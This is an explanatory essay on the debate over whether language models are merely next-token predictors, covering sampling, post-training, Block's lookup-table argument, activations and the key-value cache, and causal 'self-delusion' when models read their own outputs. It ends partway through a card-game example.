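# Language models as next-token predictors and as systems with internal representations: the debate and what it means for safety

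## What the phrase "next-token predictor" describes

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots run on large neural networks that do this. Developers first train the network to predict existing text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many writers call these systems "next-token predictors" because the network outputs only probabilities for the next token. Some people take the deflationary view that this makes it unnecessary to examine a model's internal workings when judging its safety. Their opponents reply that models plan, act on their own earlier output and hold internal states that change what they do.

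In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, name the president in 1880 in iambic pentameter. The reply opened with "In eighteen eighty, Rutherford B. Hayes" and also contained the phrase "bygone days". It can be described as a likely continuation, since each of those words had a high probability given the request and the words before it. It can also be described as the product of a plan, in which the network had selected a rhyme for "Hayes" before producing the words leading up to it. Both descriptions could be true. The verse alone does not show whether the network planned the rhyme, but researchers can test that by looking inside the network.

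### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Given the first t-1 tokens of a text, x_1 ... x_{t-1}, the network computes the conditional distribution p(x_t | x_1 ... x_{t-1}), which assigns each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Suppose a toy model, given the question "Who was US president in 1880?", assigns "Rutherford" a probability of 0.5, "James" 0.3 and "The" 0.2. A separate piece of software, the sampler, draws one of the three at random with those probabilities. If it draws "Rutherford", the software adds that token to the text and runs the network again, which now gives "Hayes" a probability of 0.8. After "Hayes", a full stop gets 0.9, so the whole three-token reply has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. This loop is called autoregressive sampling. If the first draw is "James" instead, the next distribution may put 0.9 on "Garfield", and that one draw will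 probably make the answer wrong, because Garfield won the election of 1880 but took office in 1881.

Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out a distribution is, and lower entropy means a more confident prediction. It is 1.03 nats at the first step of the example and falls to 0.33 after "James", where "Garfield" has probability 0.9 and one alternative has 0.1. Software often reshapes the distribution before sampling a token. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales, so 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

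Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of any complete text, p(x_1 ... x_T) = Π p(x_t | x_1 ... x_{t-1}). A commenter in a LessWrong thread on *The idea that ChatGPT is simply predicting the next word* noted that sampling word by word is therefore mathematically equivalent to sampling from a distribution over whole texts. Producing words one at a time does not rule out long-range structure in the text, but it does not show that the network formed a plan either. Another commenter pointed out that steps which fit a sensible long-term plan may each simply be the natural thing to write next.

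Training uses the same probabilities. Developers show the network existing text and measure the cross-entropy loss, L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x_1 ... x_{t-1}), which is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that came next. If a document contains the toy answer above, the three penalties are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is 0.34. An optimisation procedure then changes the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over an enormous corpus. The earlier tokens always come from the corpus during training, but the model generates many of them itself when it is in use.

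### What happens between text and probabilities

The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every position and adds it to that position's list. The numbers computed at each layer and position are called activations. The network computes new activations for each text, using weights that stay fixed once training ends. After the last layer, it converts the final position's numbers into a score for each vocabulary token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

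Attention moves information between positions. At each position the network computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at position t with the keys at t and all earlier positions, and gives position j the weight exp(q_t·k_j/√d) / Σ exp(q_t·k_i/√d), where the sum runs over these positions and d is the number of entries in a key. Position t receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The token "Hayes" can therefore directly affect a rhyme many words later.

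Keys and values at earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Later positions therefore use intermediate results of the earlier computation that are not visible in the printed tokens. But the weights and the text fully determine the cache, so anyone who has both can rebuild it.

### From base model to assistant

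A model with only this first stage of training is a base model, and it continues a prompt instead of answering it. Piper ran one, the small GPT-2, on her laptop and gave it the question about 1880. It continued the question with an invented clause about the first president "to resign under fire". When she added the instruction about iambic pentameter, the model continued the instruction as if it were part of a document, producing prose about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor.

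Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of a course on these methods, lists the usual stages as fine-tuning on instructions with good answers, then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In RLHF, developers use people's preferences between answers to build a reward, and train the network towards answers that score well. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance whether a sum is right. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin stresses in a *PNAS Nexus* article, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), that fine-tuning and RLHF change the same weights that encode the model's knowledge, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core.

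Reinforcement learning changes what a model's probabilities mean. If a base model gives "Rutherford" a probability of 0.5, that number estimates how often the token would come next in text like the training data. Reinforcement learning rewards whole answers, so a token's probability comes to depend partly on the kind of answer it tends to lead to. The model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but these probabilities now serve as a rule for choosing what to write, called a policy, and no longer estimate frequencies in any existing body of text.

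### Four meanings of one phrase

"Next-token predictor" can refer to a language model's training objective, the form of its output, the computation inside the network, or the whole deployed product. Much of the disagreement arises because some people defend the phrase in one sense while others attack it in another.

| Meaning | Is it true of a base model? | Is it true of a current assistant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
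| Training objective: developers trained it to predict text | Yes | Only of the first stage |
| Output: it returns probabilities for the next token | Yes | Yes |
| Computation: inside, it only looks up which words tend to follow which | An empirical question | An empirical question |
| Deployed system: the product is a predictor and nothing else | Nearly, if someone just samples from it | No, the product adds a sampler and often tools, stored memory and filters |

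As a description of output, "next-token predictor" has remained accurate through every later development. A reader commenting on Piper's article objected that models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, because fine-tuning and hidden prompts only shift the distribution. In this sense the reader is right. The description also fits the long "reasoning" that recent models produce before they answer, which the programmer Armin Ronacher points out is simply text the model writes to a scratchpad.

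It is much less clear what the objective implies about the computation, and people have drawn opposite conclusions. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book on AI risk, uses the example of a physics professor who answers a student's new question. It argues that a model must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor to predict the answer the first time it appears. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* goes further with the example of doctors who record case histories of a disease they do not understand. Writing the histories takes only observation, but predicting the next line takes knowledge of the disease, so the objective can reward skill beyond that of the people who wrote the training text.

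Both arguments concern what very good prediction would require. They do not establish that a given network predicts that well, or that it does so by that route, since a network can also lower its loss by learning shallow regularities. Experiments are needed to find out which mixture training produced in a particular model. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, took this cautious position, arguing that prediction shapes what models output but that we cannot infer from the objective how they function.

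Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* rejects the idea that language models are black boxes, because the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a working one in 200 lines of Python. That code specifies how to build and train a network, but it does not contain the weights a large model learns in training, which determine how the model responds to a given prompt. A person can understand every line and still be unable to explain why a particular model refused a particular request.

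### Parrots, gadgets and replies

"Stochastic parrot", the best-known slogan in the dispute, comes from a broader argument than its later use suggests. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had become too big. They discussed energy use, the cost of entry for poorer research groups, biased and undocumented training data, and the harm when readers mistake synthetic text for the words of someone accountable. They described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms by their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Emily Bender told Tech Brew, in *Inside Hotbutton Research Paper* (2021), that the metaphor was about people not being fooled by fluent English.

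Bender and her co-authors make one claim in the 2021 paper about what is inside the network. They state that no "model of the world" lies behind the generated text, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That may be a good reason to deny communicative intent, but it is a weaker reason to deny that the network represents anything about the world, which researchers can investigate directly. Bender and her co-authors also had some evidence about how models work, from studies in which models lost their apparent understanding once testers removed accidental cues from the test data. Those models were of the BERT generation, years older than any current assistant.

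The paper does not support the deflationary view of safety. Bender and colleagues recommended that the field put less effort into leaderboards and more into "understanding how machines are achieving the tasks in question".

Tyler Austin Harper made the sceptical case to general readers in June 2025, in the *Atlantic* essay *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*. He called language models "impressive probability gadgets" that write by making statistically informed guesses about the next word, not by thinking. In passages reproduced in Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*, he also attacked Mark Zuckerberg for selling the idea of AI friends to people whom social media had isolated. The blogger jsr6720, in *AI and the Man Behind the Curtain*, quoted the "gadgets" sentence and called the idea of statistically chained words an oversimplification that still gets at "the heart of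 the matter". Harper's sentence combines two claims. The first, that models make statistical guesses about words, is a fair summary of their output. But it doesn't establish the second, that they do so without thinking, which is a claim about the computation and about what counts as thinking.

Piper's reply to Harper rests partly on training. Her contrast between GPT-2 and Claude shows that a base model and an assistant behave differently, but she goes too far in crediting post-training with almost all of the intelligent behaviour of current systems. GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than Claude, as she partly concedes by calling it a very weak predictor, so the contrast cannot separate the effects of post-training and scale. Her critical reader claimed that almost all the information is in the base model, but neither of them offered a measurement.

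Another of her arguments fails as a claim about what such a system can output. She asks how a system that picks the most likely token could also write deliberately surprising text on request. It can because the request is part of the context, and words that would be odd in an ordinary sentence become likely once someone asks for odd words.

She is more convincing when she describes what the systems do. While she wrote the article, Claude found a base model that would run on her computer and installed it within five minutes. In another window it was modifying a video game for her, and when the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error message, read it and fixed the problem. These are one user's anecdotes and don't show how the model works internally, but they do show that somebody who expects a text-completion toy will badly misjudge the deployed product.

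### What Lin says the slogan conflates

Lin treats "just next-token predictors" as the first of six folk theories about language models. He says the description is accurate about the mechanism but misleading when people take it for a complete account of the system. He wants people to distinguish pretraining from the deployed system, the learned distribution from a particular sample from it, kinds of memory from one another, and competence at tasks from agency. He counts three kinds of memory: what the weights encode, what the current context contains, and what a product stores outside the model in logs, profiles or databases.

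The phrase "next-token predictor" mainly obscures the difference between pretraining and deployment. Every call to a deployed model still returns a distribution over tokens, but when a product treats some of the output as tool commands and puts the results back into the context, prediction becomes part of a loop that acts on the world. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected the model Codex to genomics databases and scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. That range covers several models, so it does not isolate the effect of the tools. The same article also reports a comparison that holds the model fixed, in which GPT-4's factual accuracy on the FreshQA test improved by 32.6 to 49.0% when retrieved documents were added to its prompt.

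Results also depend on how people use the model. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than a control group of physicians on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than the control group, a difference that was not significant. In a later trial, the clinician and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis. Clinicians reached 82 to 85% accuracy with this procedure, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

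Lin concludes that evaluators should treat the deployed configuration as the unit of analysis and report its prompts, tools, memory and sampling settings. This is a reply to anyone who judges a product by its pretraining objective, but a weaker reply to the deflationary view, because an evaluator could follow all of this advice without examining the model's activations. Lin also says that models encode rich internal representations but lack unified beliefs, intentions and consciousness. He relies on other literature for both claims, and his own evidence concerns performance.

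### A job or a species

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the sceptics confuse levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, partly by giving them learning algorithms. The most powerful of these, he says, is predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. In his analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding. A person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction or their next sensory input, although evolution and predictive coding built the brain they are using. By the same reasoning, a network built by next-token prediction need not contain anything that resembles a table of word frequencies.

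Alexander's example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. A line break is a token, so predicting one is literally next-token prediction. The researchers found that the model represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions along a helical curve in six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating one curve against another. Alexander tentatively explains the shape as a compromise, since a separate dimension for every character count would be wasteful and a single dimension would be too coarse.

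The argument works for the narrow conclusion that an objective does not dictate a mechanism. One good counterexample, such as the line-break study, is enough to show this, and no claim about the brain is needed. The comparison with people matters more for Alexander's claim that on every level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a human is a predictor too. He concedes that predictive coding is a "very close (not exact)" analogue of next-token prediction, and that the comparison with reproduction is "slightly off", because reproduction belongs to the outer loop and prediction to the inner one. He also gives little support for predictive coding as a principle of the brain, quoting Wikipedia's definition of the theory and saying that neuroscience increasingly accepts it.

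Alexander passes over some differences between brains and language models. A brain's next sensation depends on what its owner does, so a child who reaches for a cup changes what they see next. During pretraining, the next token is already fixed in the corpus, and the model's output can't change it. Sensations also come from the world, while the training text comes largely from people who had already selected and described parts of it. (Alexander leaves the difference between tokens and sense-data to a later article.) The comparison fails for one of the four meanings, because a language model outputs an explicit probability for every item in a fixed vocabulary and separate software draws one, and people don't speak that way.

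The deflationary view is strongest on that last difference. Its defenders can accept all of Alexander's claims about helices and world-models and still argue, from the output alone, that every reply is drawn token by token from p(x_t | x_1 ... x_{t-1}), so anyone who knows that distribution for every possible text already knows how the model will behave, whatever produces the probabilities.

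## What a conditional distribution leaves out

Written out step by step, the deflationary argument is short:

1. A language model only samples tokens from a conditional distribution.
2. A distribution has no aims or beliefs.
3. So nothing inside the model bears on whether it is safe.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine a similar argument, that successful next-token prediction explains a model's apparent assertions and so there is no need to explain them by beliefs. They reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Most people accept that a human action can have both a neural and a psychological explanation, so a sceptic must either debunk human beliefs in the same way or explain why models are different. They add that "it predicted the next token" fits any output after the fact, whereas "it can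 work out what other people believe" predicts success on further tasks. Their reply allows that models could have beliefs, but it is not evidence that any do. They also concede that when a model reports conscious experience, the sceptical explanation plausibly does compete with the explanation that the model is conscious, because its training text contains so many such reports.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that a really hard-nosed reductionist would call the models mere number crunchers rather than next-token predictors.

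The safety argument has a separate flaw, because step 3 does not follow from step 2. A program that calculates insulin doses has no aims or beliefs, but a fault in its code can still kill a patient. An inspector who skipped the code because the program "only outputs numbers" would be making a mistake, even though the program has no mind.

### Anything that types has a distribution

The first premise is true, but it rules out very little. For any process that produces a sequence of tokens, let p(x_1 ... x_t) be the probability that its output begins with x_1 ... x_t. By definition, p(x_t | x_1 ... x_{t-1}) = p(x_1 ... x_t) / p(x_1 ... x_{t-1}). Multiplying these fractions gives the probability of the whole text, just as it does for a language model. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds however the process works.

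Suppose a friend texts Anna to ask what she would like to drink. Before typing, she decides on tea half the time and coffee the other half. She then types "I would like some". Given those words, the next word is "tea" or "coffee", each with probability 0.5. Anna's typing therefore follows a conditional distribution, which has no aims or beliefs, although Anna does want a drink. Applied to Anna, the deflationary argument would wrongly imply that nothing in her head matters when we judge whether to trust her messages, because it confuses a description of her output with what produces that output.

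Unlike Anna, a language model has a fixed vocabulary and can read only a limited amount of text. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) proves that these two facts make any such model equivalent to a finite Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current state. Here the state is the text in the context window, which is the text the model can read at once. The proof holds for any architecture. A finite Markov chain amounts to a table with one row for each possible text, and each row gives the probabilities of the next token.

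### Block's machine

Philosophers were arguing about such a lookup table long before language models existed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers first list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. After the judge replies with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

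Block concluded that this machine would converse sensibly yet have "the intelligence of a toaster". He defended a view he called psychologism, which holds that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because of how they process information. He compared the machine to a man whose chess games look brilliant until somebody learns that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

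Since the machine picks at random among matching conversations, it also defines a conditional distribution over replies. Anyone who agrees with Block must therefore accept that this distribution does not determine whether a system thinks. Sceptics and their opponents can both use this point, since it applies to inferring understanding from fluent text and to inferring a lack of understanding from the form of the output.

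Several replies to Block concern the size of the table. He put the number of sensible 20-word sentences at 10^15, a figure he called arbitrary. Stringing 100 of them together gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible texts of just 100 tokens. Most of those are gibberish, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of valid ones by assuming that only b tokens can sensibly follow any text. If b is 10, the table shrinks to 50,000 × 10^99, or 5 × 10^103, rows, which is still too many to build.

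Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour. That is a fair argument against a definition, but actual networks have to fit on actual computers. Zekri and colleagues compare the 5 × 10^11 tokens in GPT-3's training data with about 10^9632 non-zero entries in its table. GPT-3 cannot have stored the table entry by entry, so it must compute nearly all of it by some more general method. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports a stronger argument that a compact program could pass the test only if it contained representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. He found the argument extremely interesting but declined to endorse it, because it would make a program's sentience depend on its efficiency. The argument also applies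 only to a program that replies sensibly throughout. A network could instead be compact because it uses shallow rules that work for common texts and fail on unusual ones.

Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence requires producing sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it is a condition on internal processing. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami rejects Block's example and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

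McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, asks where the table came from. Suppose cognitive scientists had written a program that models a human mind. A second program could work out the first program's reply to every possible conversation and store the results, without a person writing any of them. McDermott regards the table as an optimised version of the first program, and argues that anyone who grants mental states to the original should grant them to the table too. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) holds instead that a huge lookup table has packed the real computation into its code and only routes questions to answers. A harmful reply does the same damage whether the machine looked it up or worked it out. The mechanism matters to safety for a practical reason, which a much smaller table can illustrate.

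### Two ways to add

One program stores the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, a table of one million answers. A second program adds digit by digit from the right and carries a 1 whenever a column reaches 10. Someone who can ask only those million questions can't tell the two programs apart by their answers.

| Test | Table | Carrying procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any pair from 0 to 999 | Correct | Correct |
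| 1,000 + 1 | No entry | 1,001 |
| One part damaged | Deleting one entry spoils 1 answer | Removing the carry step spoils 833,625 answers |

The last figure comes from counting the sums that need no carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 55 add up to 9 or less, so 55^3 = 166,375 of the million sums are still correct and the rest are wrong. For example, the damaged procedure adds 457 and 368 and returns 715 instead of 825.

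Someone who has tested only the million sums needs to know the mechanism to predict either of the other two results. Safety testers are in a similar position, since they can try only a tiny fraction of the texts a model may receive, and developers often change a model after testing it. A real network may well fall somewhere between a table and a procedure. It could, for example, carry digits correctly for some numbers and rely on memorised answers for others.

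### What the activations add to the text

The deflationary side has a much better argument than the one at the start of this section. While the weights stay fixed, a model's activations are a function of the text so far. If X is the text and H the activations, then H = g(X) for some function g that the weights determine. The event "X = x and H = g(x)" is the same event as "X = x", so conditioning on either gives the same probabilities:

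p(next | text, activations) = p(next | text).

This equation does not hold for Anna's typing. Given only the words "I would like some", "tea" has a probability of 0.5, but somebody who also knew what she had decided could predict the word with certainty. A language model cannot have a private decision that is not determined by the text and weights. Suppose a chatbot claims to have silently picked a number from 1 to 10, but when the user asks for the number, the network gives each of the ten a probability of 0.1. The chatbot had not picked a number; the sampler picks one when it draws the token, and running the same text again may well produce a different answer.

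The activations can affect the output even when the equation holds. In 457 + 368, the two numbers determine the carry from the ones column, so once you know them, the carry adds no information about the sum. But you still need the carry to get the right sum when adding column by column. Similarly, the network computes its probabilities from its activations, so changing the activations can change the probabilities.

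The equation also describes a reader who has already worked out every consequence of the text and weights. Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who noted that most people can quickly check that 43 × 37 = 1591 but struggle to find the prime factors of 1591. In probability theory, the factors add no information once the number is known, but people would still find it useful to be told them. An evaluator who reads a model's activations may likewise learn something that the text and weights determine but that the evaluator could not have worked out from them.

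### Reading a text and writing it

The weights and the text also determine the key-value cache, so the same reasoning applies to it. If the model writes "Paris is the capital of France", and in another run a person types the same sentence in the same place, the two caches are mathematically identical. The cache therefore holds no record of who wrote the text, and a model that detects a prefill must rely on clues in the text, such as words it was unlikely to produce. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) describes the cache as redundant in a stronger sense, because software can recompute the keys and values at each layer from the list of numbers that enters that layer. The paper checks this on six models.

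Computers round numbers, so in 16-bit arithmetic (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). Software that does the same sums in another order therefore gets slightly different activations. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three open models on school mathematics problems, once with a cache and once recomputing the whole text at every step. In a 16-bit format, the texts from the two methods always diverged, even with greedy decoding. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic removed the differences in the chosen tokens.

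Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, tested rereading more directly. He used a 14-billion-parameter model that writes three lines of reasoning, merges them and then answers. On each of 200 difficult science questions, he stopped the model at the start of the merge and had it continue twice, once from the cache it had built while writing and once from a new cache built by reading the same tokens in a single pass. In a 16-bit format, the two continuations differed on 166 questions. Twenty answers changed between right and wrong, but these changes largely cancelled out, and overall accuracy moved by one percentage point. When he repeated the comparison on the same 200 texts in 32-bit arithmetic, none of the continuations differed.

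In a smaller test in the same paper, Lorup rebuilt the cache for 12 of the texts by feeding in the finished tokens one at a time. Each rebuilt cache matched the original exactly, even in 16-bit arithmetic, so the differences in the larger experiment came from how the software processed the text, not from the model having written it. Chat software often reads a user's message in one pass and generates the reply token by token, so rounding could in principle leave a faint trace that correlates with authorship. Neither paper tests whether a model can use such a trace.

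### Text, noise and the exceptions

We can make the claim about activations exact by writing the sampling step as an equation with its randomness set apart. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, use this form:

next token = the v that maximises λ_v(text) + U_v.

Here λ_v(text) is the network's score for token v, and U_v is a random number that the sampler draws separately for each token from a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. An equation like this is a structural causal model because it specifies how the token is produced, and therefore what would happen if somebody changed an input.

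The toy model from the previous section gave "Rutherford", "James" and "The" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whose logarithms are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. A sampler can add random noise to each logarithm and choose the word with the highest total. If the noise is 0.1, 1.2 and 0.3, the totals are −0.59, 0.00 and −1.31, and "James" is chosen. If a clearer question had raised "Rutherford" to 0.8 and lowered the other two to 0.1 each, the same noise would have given totals of −0.12, −1.10 and −2.00, and "Rutherford" would have been chosen. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2024) presents a method for inferring the noise behind an existing sentence, in order to work out how the sentence would have read if the model had been different. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) rewrites student essays by changing the target score in the prompt and replaying the recorded noise,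 which keeps the new essay close to the original.

In this equation, the next token depends on the text, the weights and fresh noise. Noise from earlier steps affects the next token only through the tokens it helped select, which are already in the text. p(next | text, activations) equals p(next | text) as long as nothing else enters the equation. Something else can enter in three main ways.

The simplest example is an activation edit. If a researcher replaces the activations H with other values h', the scores depend on h' as well as on the text, and p(next | text, do(H = h')) can differ from p(next | text). The notation do(H = h') means that someone set the value instead of letting the network compute it. Lorup made such an edit by swapping the entire cache between runs that had read identical tokens. In 24 texts that he had chosen because their continuations differed, the continuation followed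 the swapped-in cache every time. He repeated the test on a later version of the model, choosing texts without looking at their outcomes, and the continuation followed the swapped-in cache in all 43 cases where the continuations differed. This shows that the cache can determine what a model writes next when the text stays the same. The experiment does not identify anything meaningful stored in the two caches, because they differed only by rounding.

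Hidden reasoning is another exception if "text" means only what an observer can see. Suppose a model writes a page of reasoning and then an answer, and the product shows the user only the answer. The next token may depend heavily on the hidden page, so the visible text no longer determines the activations, although the complete text still does. If the software deletes the page and rebuilds the cache from the remaining text, that text determines the activations again. It does not if the software keeps cache entries that the model computed with the page in context. Lorup's model comes close to this last case. Its answer tokens cannot attend to the three lines of reasoning, but they can attend to the merged text, whose keys and values the network computed with the reasoning in context.

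A network could also pass hidden vectors from one step to the next without emitting a token for each step. For example, it might feed its last vector back into itself ten times before answering. A fresh run that only reads the tokens of the question and answer would skip those ten steps and produce different activations. But the equality can still hold if the silent steps involve no randomness and always follow the same rule, because the text and weights then determine the activations, and anyone who repeats the whole procedure can recover them. It fails if the network adds noise during the silent steps or carries over vectors from a conversation that is no longer in the context.

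### Two senses of "differs in kind"

People who claim that a planning system differs in kind from a next-token predictor could mean that the two have different input-output distributions, so that for at least one text they give some next token different probabilities. GPT-2 and Claude clearly differ in this sense, as Piper found when she gave them the same question. Researchers can establish such a difference by comparing outputs, without looking inside either system.

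They could also mean that the two systems produce the same distribution by different mechanisms. If nobody ever asks about a number above 999, the adding table and the carrying procedure differ only in mechanism. Two models could likewise assign the same probability to every word of the verse about Rutherford B. Hayes, although one chose its rhyme in advance and the other did not. Comparing their outputs on unaltered text would never distinguish them. Editing the models' internal states might, because replacing the planned rhyme in the first model could change the words that lead up to it, whereas the second has no planned rhyme to replace.

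The equality p(next | text, activations) = p(next | text) means that two runs of one unedited model on the same text cannot differ in the first sense, but it does not limit how much two models can differ in the second. Anyone with the full table of 10^470 rows could ignore such differences when predicting what an unmodified model will write. But evaluators see only a small sample of the rows, and two models that agree on all of those may disagree on the next one, as the two adding programs do at 1,000 + 1.

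## A model's own outputs as evidence and as actions

A weather forecaster's advice to bring an umbrella is evidence of rain because she checked the radar first, but the same advice chosen by a coin toss is not. Language models learn from text by people who, like the forecaster, often knew things they did not write down. The text a model generates may be more like the advice chosen by coin toss. Yet when the model reads back its own sentence, it computes the same probabilities as it would if someone else had written it, apart from rounding.

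### A prize and a frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trains on records of many such games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

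Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the player opens. For the expert, P(a | θ) is 1 when a = θ and 0 otherwise. Since θ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the expert opens box 1 in half of the games:

P(a = 1) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the prize is in box 1, once we have seen the expert open it:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1.

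So P(prize | a = 1) = 1, and the same is true for box 2. Anyone watching the expert should predict a prize every time.

Now the model plays. It has no information about θ, so it samples a box from P(a), which amounts to tossing a coin. The toss doesn't move the prize, and each location still has a probability of 1/2:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = P(prize | θ = 1, a = 1) × 1/2 + P(prize | θ = 2, a = 1) × 1/2 = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

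But if the software adds "box 1" to the text and runs the model again, the model predicts a prize with probability 1. It would have done the same after "box 2". Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The two answers differ because the prize's location, θ, is a hidden common cause of which box the expert opens and what is inside it. The expert's choice therefore carries information about the location. A coin toss carries none, so the calculation for do(a) weights the two locations by P(θ) rather than P(θ | a). To do that calculation, you have to know what causes what. If a host hid the prize in whichever box the player named, the records would look the same, but a random choice would win every time.

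The error also affects what a model does when it has to choose repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model imitates this expert without knowing which arm is best. If it treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, the odds that this arm is the best one, compared with any other, go up by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3, so they end up twice as high as before the pull. If the model instead treats the pull as an intervention, it leaves out the factor of 6, and the odds fall to a third of what they were.

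In three 20-round runs without the correction, the model pulled one wrong arm 19 times in the first, settled on the best arm in the second, and pulled a different wrong arm 14 times in the third. With the correction, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the doubling explains why the uncorrected model gets stuck.

### The author called Maxwell

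*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from language in which somebody asks a model about a research paper whose author it can't identify, and it guesses "Maxwell". The name is now part of the text the model uses to predict the next token. In the training data, people who named a paper's author had usually seen the title page, so the model continues as though Maxwell were known to be the author.

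Suppose five authors are equally likely and the people who wrote the training data always named the right one. Then the probability that Maxwell wrote the paper is 1 if a person named him, but 1/5 if the model drew his name at random. The unknown author corresponds to the hidden prize.

The general rule is similar. Suppose a user writes the first word x_1, the model writes x_2 and the user writes x_3. If θ stands for whatever the people behind the training text knew but did not write down, its probability after reading three words by such people is proportional to

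P(x_3 | θ, x_1, x_2) × P(x_2 | θ, x_1) × P(x_1 | θ) × P(θ).

When the model wrote x_2, we should keep the first factor but drop the second, because θ did not influence that word. If the user replies "no, it wasn't Maxwell", the reply is evidence about the author, although the model's own guess was not.

Both papers suggest that this error contributes to models inventing facts and then defending them, but neither tests this on a language model. Real authors also make mistakes, so a good predictor would put the probability somewhat below 1 even after reading a person's claim.

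### Three cards

A predictor can also be wrong about who is playing. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player puts down three cards in turn, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that begins with a heart wins with probability 1/2. A sequence that begins with a diamond but includes a heart always loses. A diamond is therefore the best opening for a player who will follow it with two more.

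Suppose a model learns to predict players who choose every card at random, and learns this perfectly. There are eight sequences, each with probability 1/8. One of them is three diamonds, so P(diamond first and win) = 1/8. Four begin with a heart and win half the time, so P(heart first and win) = 4/8 × 1/2 = 1/4. Altogether P(win) = 3/8. To get good play out of the model, its developers put a marker for "this player won" at the start of the text and let it continue. It then opens with a diamond with probability

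P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3.

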